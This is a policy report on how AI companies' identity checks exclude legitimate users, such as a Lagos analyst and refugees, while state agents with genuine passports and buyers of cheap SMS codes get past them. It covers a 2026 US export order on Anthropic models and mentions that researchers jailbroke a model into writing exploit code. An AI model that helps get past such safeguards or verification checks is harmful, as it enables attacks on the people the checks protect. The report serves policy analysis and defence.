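A one-time code usually travels from a messaging company through one or more foreign carriers to the applicant's network. Any of these companies can delay the message or block it as spam, and the codes often expire within minutes. An applicant whose code never arrives sees the same screen as someone who typed a false number. OpenAI's WhatsApp option helps Nigerians who have a smartphone and a data connection.

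Governments sometimes cut that connection. Uganda's government shut off the internet for about five days around the presidential election of January 2021. A text message could still arrive during such a shutdown, but the applicant could not open the page that asks for the code. In February 2024, during Sudan's civil war, much of the country lost both phone and internet service. A shutdown of a few days delays someone who only wants to open an account. It is more serious if it begins while a hospital's security staff are waiting for approval to investigate an attack.

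In April 2022 the Nigerian government ordered phone companies to block outgoing calls from SIM cards that their owners had not linked to a National Identification Number (NIN). Press reports at the time put the number at more than 70 million lines, over a third of those in use. Fewer people than that were affected, because many Nigerians own several SIM cards. So many lines were unlinked because most Nigerians had no NIN. Only 72.7 million people had one in January 2022, according to Business Journal's *NIMC Reports 122m NIN Enrolment as at July 2025*.

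The 2022 order blocked outgoing calls, so a barred line could still receive a code. But National Daily's *NIMC hits 110m NIN registrations amid digital push* reports that in August 2024 the telecoms regulator gave phone companies a "final deadline" of 14 September to finish linking every SIM card to a NIN. Anyone registering a new SIM now needs a NIN first. NIN enrolment grew by two-thirds between January 2022 and July 2025. The SIM rules probably contributed, though the government also began requiring a NIN for student loans and farm subsidies during those years.

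Because of the linking, phone checks and document checks in Nigeria now depend on the same register, so an AI company can't treat them as independent evidence. A person missing from the register will fail both, and if it has someone's name wrong, a second check will repeat the error.

### Two applicants

A hypothetical security analyst at a small payments firm in Lagos shows how these gaps combine. She wants access to the lower level of OpenAI's or Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. She has a NIN slip, the official app and a voter card, but no passport or driving licence.

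Her SIM card is registered in her own name, and she receives OpenAI's code by WhatsApp. She can pay if her bank allows dollar payments on her card. At the document check, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse the app, and they may also refuse the slip. Her voter card is plastic and has no expiry date, but neither company lists voter cards among its examples of accepted documents, and Kliashchou notes that the Nigerian one lacks security features.

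A Nigerian analyst may need a passport to apply for access from an AI company. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, she needs a birth certificate or a sworn declaration of age, proof of her state of origin, and a guarantor who already has a passport. She also has to visit an office to give her fingerprints. In September 2025 the fee for the cheapest passport doubled to 100,000 naira, more than the monthly minimum wage of 70,000. An analyst can probably afford it, but her application to the AI company has to wait until the passport arrives.

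She could instead order the national card through her bank, and the identity agency estimates that this will take two or three working days. The card is also a payment card, and both AI companies refuse bank cards, so she would pass only if the software recognised it as an identity document. Her employer could also apply as an organisation, represented by a colleague who has a passport.

The other applicant is a Sudanese microbiologist who fled Khartoum in 2023 and lives in Kampala. Her passport has since expired, and she has a refugee card from the Ugandan government.

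OpenAI asks for a document from "your country's government", but a refugee in Uganda with a Ugandan refugee card has a document from a government that isn't her own. OpenAI can't mean the phrase literally, because it also accepts residence permits, which people get from a foreign government. Whether a refugee card counts as a residence permit is unclear. Anthropic asks only that "a government" issued the document, and her card meets that condition. In both cases, Persona's software has to recognize the card. Some online exam services accept stamped certificates from the UN refugee agency, so a company can admit refugees if it chooses to.

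A Sudanese refugee in Uganda could put herself at risk by renewing her passport. She would have to approach the state she fled, and under the 1951 Refugee Convention a person who voluntarily accepts that state's protection again can lose refugee status. Uganda can issue her a refugee travel document, which resembles a passport, but its machine-readable lines carry a code for refugees instead of a nationality. Software that expects a country there may reject the document.

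Only organisations can apply to OpenAI's biology programme, so a refugee scientist could not join on her own even with a perfect identity document. If a laboratory in Kampala employs her, a Ugandan colleague can submit the application and the laboratory can pay, so she needs neither a passport nor a bank card. If she is out of work, as many refugee scientists are, having no institution to vouch for her is a bigger obstacle than her refugee card, because OpenAI offers her no other route.

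### Do skilled people have passports anyway?

Few of the 800 million people without an ID are skilled enough to need these tools or would apply for help with an exploit this year, so it would be misleading to cite them all as victims of an AI company's rules. Some are children. According to the World Bank, adults without an ID in low-income countries are more likely to live in rural areas, to have only primary schooling or less, and to be out of work. Adults with less schooling are also less likely to own a phone. In low- and middle-income countries, 75% of adults without secondary education own one, compared with 93% of those with it.

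The reply is weaker for people who have the wrong kind of ID. Findex interviewers ask about one particular ID in each country, using its local name, so a 95% rate does not measure how many people have a passport or a card that Persona's software can read. A professional who never goes abroad may have no reason to buy a passport. Findex would probably count the Lagos analyst, who has a NIN, as having an ID.

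Having a passport is also not enough. Alenezi, the Saudi security researcher who repeatedly failed OpenAI's check, had both a passport and a national identity card, and reported testing only systems whose owners had authorised it. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a skilled person with documents and permission can still fail.

In low-income countries, adults under 25 are less likely to have an ID than older adults, and people can teach themselves to find software flaws before they have a degree or a job. Refugees are another exception, because many of them still have their skills and once had passports but can no longer renew them.

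The number of skilled people these checks shut out is therefore probably small compared with the headline figures, but nobody has measured it. An association of security professionals in Lagos or Nairobi could measure it among its members by asking which documents they have and whether they have tried to verify their identity. Even a small number could matter a great deal, because an analyst who can't get the tool may be the only person defending a firm's customer accounts.

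## What changes when the state that runs the registry is part of the threat?

The analyst in Lagos and the microbiologist in Kampala struggle with slow offices, expired papers and software that may not recognise a card. In other countries, the government that controls the ID register may want a particular applicant refused or one of its own officers admitted.

The World Bank's 2021 ID4D dataset includes only six countries known to have a completely independent national ID authority. In at least 93 countries, the authority sat inside an interior or home affairs ministry, which often runs the police as well. At least 129 countries require their nationals to register, and at least 152 systems collect biometrics, usually fingerprints and facial images. Banks in 65 of the 73 countries with data require the national ID to open an account, so officials who can cancel an ID can also make it hard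 to pay for anything online.

An interior ministry's control of the registry is not in itself a sign of abuse. Spain's National Police issue the country's identity cards, and a Spaniard wrongly refused one can go to court. Nicaragua's electoral council issues its identity cards. The council was for decades a separate branch of government on paper, but that did little to protect critics of President Daniel Ortega. The World Bank's count does not measure whether anyone can overrule the officials who run the registry.

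### Papers withheld

Critics of the Belarusian government who live abroad must either let their passports expire or risk detention to renew them. On 4 September 2023, President Alexander Lukashenko signed a decree barring embassies and consulates from issuing or renewing passports, so citizens abroad have to go home for a new one. Human Rights Watch's *Belarus* (2023) cites an estimate of 200,000 to 500,000 Belarusians in exile. Dozens of people who went back had already faced detention or charges, some over social media posts. Consulates still offer a "certificate of return" to anyone without a valid passport, but it allows only one entry into Belarus and can't be used to leave, according to the state news agency BelTA's *MFA clarifies entry and exit rules for Belarusians holding foreign citizenship* (2026).

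Nicaraguan courts stripped 452 people of their nationality between February 2023 and September 2024, and only one of them still lives in the country, according to the UN Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2025). The government has also refused to renew the passports of many other Nicaraguans abroad, who remain citizens in law but cannot prove it.

Russia adopted a similar method in August 2026. Its consulates may no longer issue passports to people abroad who have been convicted in absentia of a crime or of certain administrative offences, such as "discrediting" the army. The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Targeting Exiled Russians Convicted in Absentia* (2026) reports that the Justice Ministry will keep a register of these people and share it with the FSB (the domestic security service), the tax service and the central bank. People on the register also lose remote banking and online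 state services, and the state freezes their assets, so a single entry can take away both the passport and the Russian bank account. Euronews' *Russia strips rights of citizens abroad in sweeping new 'traitor' law* (2026) reports that lawyers described the result as "de facto loss of citizenship".

Exiles can often get by on papers from the country that took them in, until those expire too. Meduza's *Russians abroad are losing access to passport renewals and other consular services* (2026) describes Sergei, a Belarusian importer in Gdansk whose passport expired at the end of 2023. He leased a car with only his Polish residence permit, which OpenAI also accepts. The permit expired in the summer of 2026, and a new one takes two years or more in Gdansk. Poland gives Belarusians a free travel document, but it is valid only with a residence permit. A bank has refused him a mortgage, and he would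 now fail OpenAI's check for the same reason, since OpenAI does not accept expired documents.

Some public authorities have changed their rules for people whose governments refuse to renew their passports. Since May 2026 Cyprus has granted residence permits to Belarusians with expired passports, according to Meduza's *Cyprus starts granting residency to Belarusians with expired passports* (2026). The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, advises municipalities to accept that Belarusians lack a passport without asking for a refusal letter from their embassy. An AI company could accept expired passports from a short list of governments known to refuse renewals. It would want a second piece of evidence, because photos become outdated and old passports can end up with someone else.

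Nothing on the page of a passport shows that the state has cancelled it, so a check that relies on a photo of the passport will pass it until the printed expiry date. A check against a live database will refuse it, but the issuing government decides what goes into the database. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey cancelled the passports of many thousands of people and reported large numbers of them to Interpol's list of lost and stolen documents. A company that ties its check more closely to the issuing state will catch more forgeries, but it will also enforce more of that state's cancellations.

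### Genuine papers for invented people

On 2 March 2018 three Russians flew to London under the names Alexander Petrov, Ruslan Boshirov and Sergey Fedotov. Two days later a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. The Dawn Sturgess Inquiry, a British public inquiry named after a woman later killed by the same poison, concluded that all three names were false. It identified the men as Aleksandr Mishkin, Anatoliy Chepiga and Denis Sergeev, and linked them to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. But British police said the passports were genuine (*UK names two Russians for attempted murder of Skripals*, The Jerusalem Post, 2018).

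A camera check cannot catch a passport like Petrov's. The layout is right because the proper office printed the passport, and the selfie matches because the photograph shows the man carrying it. Reading the chip would not help either, because the state that invented the name also digitally signs the chip's data.

The Russian registry would probably have returned a match for Petrov, a suspect in the Skripal poisoning. Bellingcat's *Skripal Poisoning Suspect's Passport Data Shows Link to Security Services* (2018) found that he had a real file in the central passport database, with an internal passport issued in November 2009. But the full file was suspicious. It held no address or valid document from before 2009, did not list the passport he had used to fly to London, and carried a stamp reading "Do not provide any information". Three other men with the same name and birth date had ordinary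 files going back years. A foreign company that queries a registry learns only whether there is a match, so it would not have seen these problems.

Having to provide supporting papers did not stop Petrov and Boshirov. In visa applications, Petrov told Sweden in 2014 that he had worked for a company called Mitel since March 2012, the Netherlands in 2016 that he had worked for an engineering firm since October 2013, and Britain in 2017 that he had been at a trading company since March 2015. The bank letters that he and Boshirov gave the Dutch showed the same account number and the same balance, down to the kopek. Most of these contradictions appear only when someone compares the applications, as the inquiry did. An AI company normally sees only the applications it receives. Persona, which serves both Anthropic and OpenAI, could more easily compare applications across companies, if its contracts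 and privacy law allow it. The drawback is that a private company would then hold a file on everyone who applies.

Refusing Russian passports would not keep out every Russian intelligence officer, because some have used other countries' papers. Polskie Radio's *Russian 'spy factory' uncovered in Brazil* (2025), citing The New York Times, reports that at least nine obtained Brazilian passports and other documents by exploiting a patchy civil registry and corruption. One was Sergey Cherkasov, who lived as Victor Muller Ferreira. The NZ Herald reports that his Brazilian passport, voter card, military-service certificate and birth certificate were all genuine, though Ferreira had never existed. Brazil's government was not part of the plot, but its weak registry gave Russian officers passports with a better reputation than their own.

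Evidence of a career is open to the same abuse. According to a US Department of Justice court filing in Cherkasov's case, officers known as illegals earn degrees, take jobs and join professional associations to make their false identities more convincing. Cherkasov earned a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University. Anthropic's requirements for its higher levels, such as testing certificates and client references, would slow down an officer who wanted access next week but do much less against one whose employer had planned for several years.

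### What a lookup or a text message gives away

A check can also harm an honest applicant who passes it. When a company checks a name and number against a national register, whoever runs the register learns which company asked, about whom, and when. A year of queries from firms that offer hacking tools would give an interior ministry a list of citizens who wanted them. Nigeria's NINAuth app could leave such a record. A company can check a photograph of a document without contacting the office that issued it.

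Text messages have a similar weakness. The applicant's phone network can read an ordinary text, and a one-time code usually comes with the name of the company that sent it, so a government with power over the network can find out who is signing up. If it can also hold back the message and read the code, it can take over any account that the code alone can open.

In April 2016 someone broke into the Telegram accounts of two Russian opposition activists, Oleg Kozlovsky and Georgy Alburov. At the time, the messaging service let users log in with only a texted code. Kozlovsky said that the phone company MTS had switched off his text messages shortly before the intruder requested a code, and switched them back on afterwards. MTS denied acting deliberately. In August, Reuters reported similar break-ins to more than a dozen Iranian accounts. The researchers Collin Anderson and Claudio Guarnieri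 attributed them to a group whose targets matched the interests of Iran's security services. They thought the phone company had probably helped, but could not prove it. The group had also identified some 15 million Iranian phone numbers with Telegram accounts. A sign-up page that reveals whether a number already has an account would let an attacker compile a similar list.

OpenAI's strictest account setting turns off recovery by text, so people in Daybreak cannot have their accounts taken over that way. The phone network could still see the text OpenAI sent them when they first registered a number. Sending the code through WhatsApp hides it from the network, but opening a WhatsApp account normally requires a code sent to the same number.

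Myanmar shows what a government can do when it joins phone records to identity records. Reuters reported in May 2021 that, in the months before that February's military coup, the authorities had ordered phone and internet companies to install equipment for intercepting calls and messages. Telenor, a Norwegian operator with about 18 million customers there, sold its business in 2022, saying it could not stay without activating such equipment in breach of European sanctions. The customers' records went to the new owners. The military government has since ordered phone companies to block SIM cards that lack valid identity details, and rights groups say its forces check travellers' and hotel guests' identity details against a database of wanted people. A text from an American AI company to a registered SIM card in Yangon adds little to such records, but it may draw attention to someone who secures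 the opposition's phones.

UN News' *Nicaragua* (2026) describes a Nicaraguan intelligence network that links the army and police with the migration authorities, the telecoms regulator and diplomatic missions, and uses consulates to track exiles. An exile who tries to renew her passport to pass an identity check has to give her details to that network.

### Real names by law in China

China already requires real names for AI services. Its rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, cover text as well as images and require providers to verify each user's identity, for example by phone or identity card number, before the user can publish anything. In practice, people register with a mobile number. Phone companies must record who buys each number and, since December 2019, scan the buyer's face, so the number can be traced to a person. Rules on generative AI from August 2023 also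 require providers to act against users who break the law, report them and keep records.

Under these rules it costs more to open accounts in bulk, and the police have a name to start from when an account turns up in a fraud case. But a name doesn't show whether the user is the hospital engineer or the intruder, and the intruder may have bought the name. Chinese police have campaigned since October 2020 against people who sell their own SIM and bank cards, which suggests that such sellers were still easy to find after years of compulsory registration. Users can also avoid registering altogether, because Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models.

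Hackers who work for a state have little to fear from that state knowing their names. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, with breaking into computers on behalf of China's police and state security ministries. A verified name deters such hackers only if investigators in another country can obtain it.

In July 2025 China added a voluntary national service that verifies a person's identity once and issues a code they can give websites instead of their name and identity number. The code limits what a company learns, but the Ministry of Public Security can still connect it to the person. Exiles and dissidents need protection from the issuer, which only some credentials that promise privacy provide.

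### Two applicants from one country

Two hypothetical Nicaraguans live in San José, Costa Rica. One is a woman who handles computer security for a newspaper in exile. Her passport expired in 2024, and the consulate refused to renew it. The other is a man who works for Nicaraguan intelligence and wants to hack her colleagues' phones. He has a valid passport in his own name and a nominal job at a small IT firm. He could use a false name, as the suspects in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning did, but he doesn't need one because nobody outside the intelligence service knows he works for it.

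Both applicants want the lowest level of cybersecurity access, which covers malware analysis. Both connect from Costa Rica, have local phone numbers and can pay. Her passport fails the document check. If Costa Rica has recognised her as a refugee and given her a residence card, she can use that and will probably pass. If her claim is still pending, she has only provisional papers, which Anthropic's rule against temporary paper IDs may exclude. Anthropic would let her ask for help through a form, whereas OpenAI's support staff could not change the result.

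He passes on his first attempt, and everything in his application is true except his reason for applying. A week later he uploads a piece of spyware and asks why a phone's defences detected it, which she might also have done.

A live check against the Nicaraguan government's registry would have made matters worse. If the government had cancelled the journalist's passport, she would have been rejected even if it hadn't expired, and the government would have learned that she had applied. The other applicant's passport would have matched. A better way to tell them apart is to ask people who know their work and don't answer to the Nicaraguan government, such as the journalist's editor or a press freedom group. The other applicant may also find someone to vouch for him, but that would take him longer than showing a passport.

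Even if she is approved, she may hand over her login if officials threaten her brother in Managua, and a security key would not prevent that. UN News reports that the Nicaraguan government retaliates against exiles' relatives at home. Under Anthropic's October rules for organisations, the risk that someone might compel access was a ground for refusal. If the same reasoning were applied to individuals, the danger to her family would count against her.

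### Are most attackers ordinary criminals?

Few hostile users can get a government to issue them a false passport. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found an espionage motive in about 17% of the breaches it studied and a financial motive in most of the others. Someone who wants a PHP exploit to plant ransomware usually has to buy a forged document, pay a nominee or rent a phone number to receive a code, and each of these costs money and can go wrong. Most people seeking the everyday tools of cybercrime have no state to help them, so an identity check can still be worth having even if any intelligence service could pass it.

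Identity checks are less reliable where officials protect criminals. In 2017 the United States charged two FSB officers with hiring criminal hackers to break into Yahoo accounts. Hackers with that kind of protection might also get official identity documents in false names.

The reply fails for spying on particular people. Governments are the main customers for software that takes over a journalist's or an exile's phone, so a dangerous applicant seeking help with such software is quite likely to be someone like the officer in San José. Nicaragua also has far fewer skilled engineers than Russia or China, so a strong model would add more to what its intelligence services can already do.

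Governments are among the most likely attackers of power grids and similar systems. Russia and China have experienced teams and other ways to get strong models, so keeping their officers out of an American company's programme delays the threat but doesn't remove it. States with a security service but few engineers have more to gain from getting past the identity check.

In biology, many people worry most about small groups with no state behind them. Such groups are unlikely to get a government to issue them false identities, but they may not need any. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited a virologist, a physician and a chemist from good universities, all Japanese citizens with real names and degrees. This is a reason to rely on laboratories that know their staff, as OpenAI does in its biology programme. But a government that appoints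 the head of a laboratory can also get a letter vouching for anyone it chooses.

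## What happened when access was made to depend on nationality?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that, for 18 days, made access to Anthropic's two newest models depend on the user's nationality. The exile in San José and the intelligence officer who threatens her colleagues would both have failed this test, because neither is American. Anthropic had no way to apply the test, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

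### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and disabled both models that evening. Its older models stayed available.

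On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The partners that regained access were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and users worldwide had access again from 1 July.

### Is an answer an export?

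Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

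Lutnick's order also covered foreigners inside the United States, relying on the idea of a "deemed export". Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. For instance, if a factory in Ohio shows a visiting Indian engineer how to make a controlled component, it has exported that knowledge to India.

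It is much less clear that answering a prompt exports anything. When someone in Lagos sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on a server, and only text travels back. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might be controlling. Weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign staff at Anthropic. Particular answers might also qualify, because the law's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A working exploit could perhaps meet that definition, but a meeting summary could not. The broadest possibility is that any use of the model counts.

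BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website. The House's January vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that most members thought existing law did not cover remote use.

The government's best reply is that enough access to a model can transfer part of the technology itself through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a close parallel that weakens the reply. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to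 the source code.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, so he did not concede the legal argument.

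### Why Anthropic cut off Americans too

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic first explained briefly that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". Within days, lawyers and journalists were explaining that the company could not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut the models down because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

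That applies only to one evening in June. Anthropic might have built a workable check if it had had six months, and it never tried one whose errors outsiders could count. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. It did put American customers on Anthropic's side of the dispute. Still, most companies would probably have done the same with an hour and a half to act and criminal penalties for a mistake.

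Anthropic's ordinary ID checks would not have solved the problem, because they confirm identity and accept documents, such as driving licences, that usually don't show citizenship.

### What a nationality check would need

The test depended on immigration status as well as nationality. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual. Protected individuals include refugees and people granted asylum in the United States. The trade site Cyber Security News reported that the order applied to Anthropic's non-citizen employees, but those with green cards were exempt.

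A company applying this definition would have to ask each user for proof of American status. Permanent residents could show a green card and many citizens a passport, but about half of Americans don't have a passport and would need a birth or naturalisation certificate. A birth certificate has no photograph to compare with a selfie. Read literally, a licence requirement for "any destination worldwide" also covers an American citizen using Fable 5 in Nairobi, though Anthropic described the order as applying only to foreign nationals.

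For everyone else the test was simple, since no foreign document could help. The analyst in Lagos could have spent 100,000 naira on a passport and still had no access. Her papers would matter again under a narrower order that barred only the nationals of certain countries, but that order would be harder to apply. A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British for export purposes, even on a visit to Germany or the United States. When the answer is unclear, BIS looks at the person's family, professional and financial ties, which a camera check cannot assess.

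The table applies these rules to some hypothetical users, first under the June order and then under an imagined ban on Russian and Chinese nationals.

| User | June order | Ban on Russians and Chinese | The difficulty in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio without a passport | Allowed | Allowed | A driving licence rarely proves citizenship |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Allowed | Allowed | A Chinese passport alone would give the wrong answer |
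| Indian engineer in Texas on a work visa | Barred | Allowed | None, if the Indian passport is genuine and there is no later citizenship or residency |
| Russian citizen, later a permanent resident of Britain | Barred | Allowed | The British residence status decides, not the passport |
| French citizen who later became Russian too | Barred | Barred | The French passport does not mention Russia |
| Nigerian in Lagos with only a NIN slip | Barred | Allowed | Legal residents of Nigeria also have a NIN, so it does not prove citizenship |

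The French citizen who later became Russian and a Russian officer with a genuine Brazilian passport like Cherkasov's could both pass by not mentioning their Russian citizenship. The Nigerian, though honest, may have no proof of nationality that a foreign company can confirm. If a company risked prosecution for admitting the wrong person but no penalty for refusing the right one, it would have good reason to refuse everyone whose papers it couldn't confirm.

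Foreign staff raise a different difficulty, because an employer can't simply close their accounts. BIS licenses foreign employees to work with controlled technology, but it returns any application that covers more than one person, so a firm with 200 foreign engineers would have to file 200 applications. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) calls for a valid passport, visa and work permit, every citizenship held, details of any military service, and a CV with every gap explained. The employer then reports each year on whether anything has changed. BIS normally approves these applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion, but under the military intelligence provision that Lutnick cited, it starts from a presumption of denial. Rozenshtein warned that a strict control could bar the researchers needed to fix the model.

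Many people use Claude without an Anthropic account. For example, a software firm might build a product on the model and sell it to a hospital, where a nurse from Manila on a work visa uses it. Anthropic sees the software firm's key, the firm sees the hospital's subscription, and only the hospital knows the nurse's immigration status. American employers record that status on a form when they hire someone, but immigration law forbids them to use the form for most other purposes. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised both developers and their customers to consider controls for assessing users' nationality. Each firm in the chain would have to rely on the next one's answers, and patients using the hospital's website would presumably have to answer questions about their nationality too.

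### A flaw that had no nationality

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not set out the evidence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public. According to Rozenshtein, he said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

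Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the results were ordinary. It gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company argued that recalling a product over a finding like this would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

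Whoever was right about the danger, nationality was a poor filter for it. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it, including American criminals. Because nearly all foreign military intelligence officers are foreigners, an order against foreigners would catch most of those who applied honestly. But it would also refuse the roughly 96% of the world's population who aren't American in order to stop a few agencies, which are also the most capable of getting around it. The regulation that Lutnick cited lists the GRU, whose officers travelled to Salisbury on genuine passports in false names.

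The dispute ended with changes to the model's safeguards, and users did not have to show passports. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and more joint testing. The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before, which affects programmers of every nationality.

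Access partially reopened on 26 June for a list of institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees". For foreigners at those organisations, access now depended on their employer rather than their nationality. A Nigerian engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5, while an equally skilled one at a bank in Lagos could not. Anthropic's international partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access.

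### The view from African capitals

African governments learned of the order from the news, wrote Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She is concerned that one foreign government could end access overnight, without warning or appeal. She does not claim that African governments lost much in this case. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few institutions anywhere depended on it.

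Wayan Vota drew the same lesson on the development technology site ICTworks. He imagined a health worker in a poor country whose screening tool runs on an American model, and called such a tool "a borrowed capability". In June, a tool like that would have kept working if it ran on one of Anthropic's older models. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, objects to reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies in *The Anthropic episode*, which is mainly about Europe. Abdillahi's argument doesn't depend on intent, though, because users in Accra lose a tool whether or not Washington was thinking of them.

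Abdillahi cites as a precedent the encryption dispute of the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and American firms sold foreigners deliberately weakened products. In Abdillahi's account, the controls gave way because of open-source alternatives, commercial demand and pressure from Europe, and African countries benefited without having had a say. The same split could happen with AI, with full models at home and weaker ones abroad.

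Abdillahi sees a drawback in each way of reducing the dependence:

- Making AI companies host their models in Africa would not put them out of reach, because American export law follows the company and its technology wherever the servers stand.
- Chinese suppliers would replace one foreign dependence with another.
- African-built models could take five to ten years.
- Bargaining as a bloc, through the African Union, is slow.

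Abdillahi still puts bargaining first because it could begin now. But Abdillahi also describes Africa as having almost no AI infrastructure "to fall back on or bargain with", which weakens the proposal. European governments in the 1990s had a large market and firms that could supply the alternative. The June order also lasted 18 days, less time than 55 member states would need to agree on a position. An African Union agreement would therefore have to be in place before the next order. It would also have to specify what proof of nationality American companies must accept. Otherwise, the analyst in Lagos could be exempt and still unable to show that she is Nigerian.

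## How do people who should be refused get in?

People with something to hide can buy the proof of identity that the analyst in Lagos struggles to provide. Sellers openly offer phone codes and ready-made accounts. Since AI companies began asking for documents, sellers have also offered people who will use their own faces and papers to take a check for someone else. The prices they charge are a rough measure of how well each check works, though the price data are good for phone codes but poor for any stricter check.

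### What a texted code costs

Sellers with large stocks of phone numbers receive one-time codes for customers, many of whom want fake accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, Science, 2025) tracked the daily price of this service for 197 countries and more than 500 online platforms.

The team's data come from the sellers' own price lists, which it tracks through its Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and looked closely at the top ten. The index uses the four or five that openly publish both prices and stock. A program collects the figures, and the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. OpenAI is one of the platforms on the sellers' lists.

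The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table's last column multiplies them by 20,000, roughly the size of a network of Claude accounts that Anthropic found in 2026.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one code | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $98,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64,800 |
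| United States | $0.26 | $5,200 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1,600 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one.

The researchers also bought some codes to see whether they worked. Only 21% of their attempts to verify a fake American Facebook account succeeded with one large seller, compared with more than 90% with another. If a buyer has to pay for every attempt, failures would raise the cost of 20,000 working accounts at the American price to about $24,800 with the first seller and to under $5,800 with the second.

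All these prices are averages for ordinary platforms such as shops, games and social networks, and they cover only the phone check. They don't show what an account costs at a company that also asks for a document and a selfie.

### Why the cheapest country sets the price

Someone opening accounts in bulk has no reason to care where a phone number comes from and can buy the cheapest one a company accepts. If the company accepts numbers from all five countries in the table, the buyer pays the Russian price. If it excludes Russia, as OpenAI does, the buyer pays the British price, which is two cents higher. Doubling the cost of Japanese SIM cards would not change what the buyer pays.

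Honest applicants can't choose which country their number comes from, as bulk buyers can. The analyst in Lagos has a Nigerian number, and if an AI company became stricter about Nigerian numbers, she would bear the whole burden while the bulk buyer kept using British ones. Trusting only rich countries wouldn't help either, because the sellers keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and the United Kingdom, at average prices of 26 cents and 10 cents.

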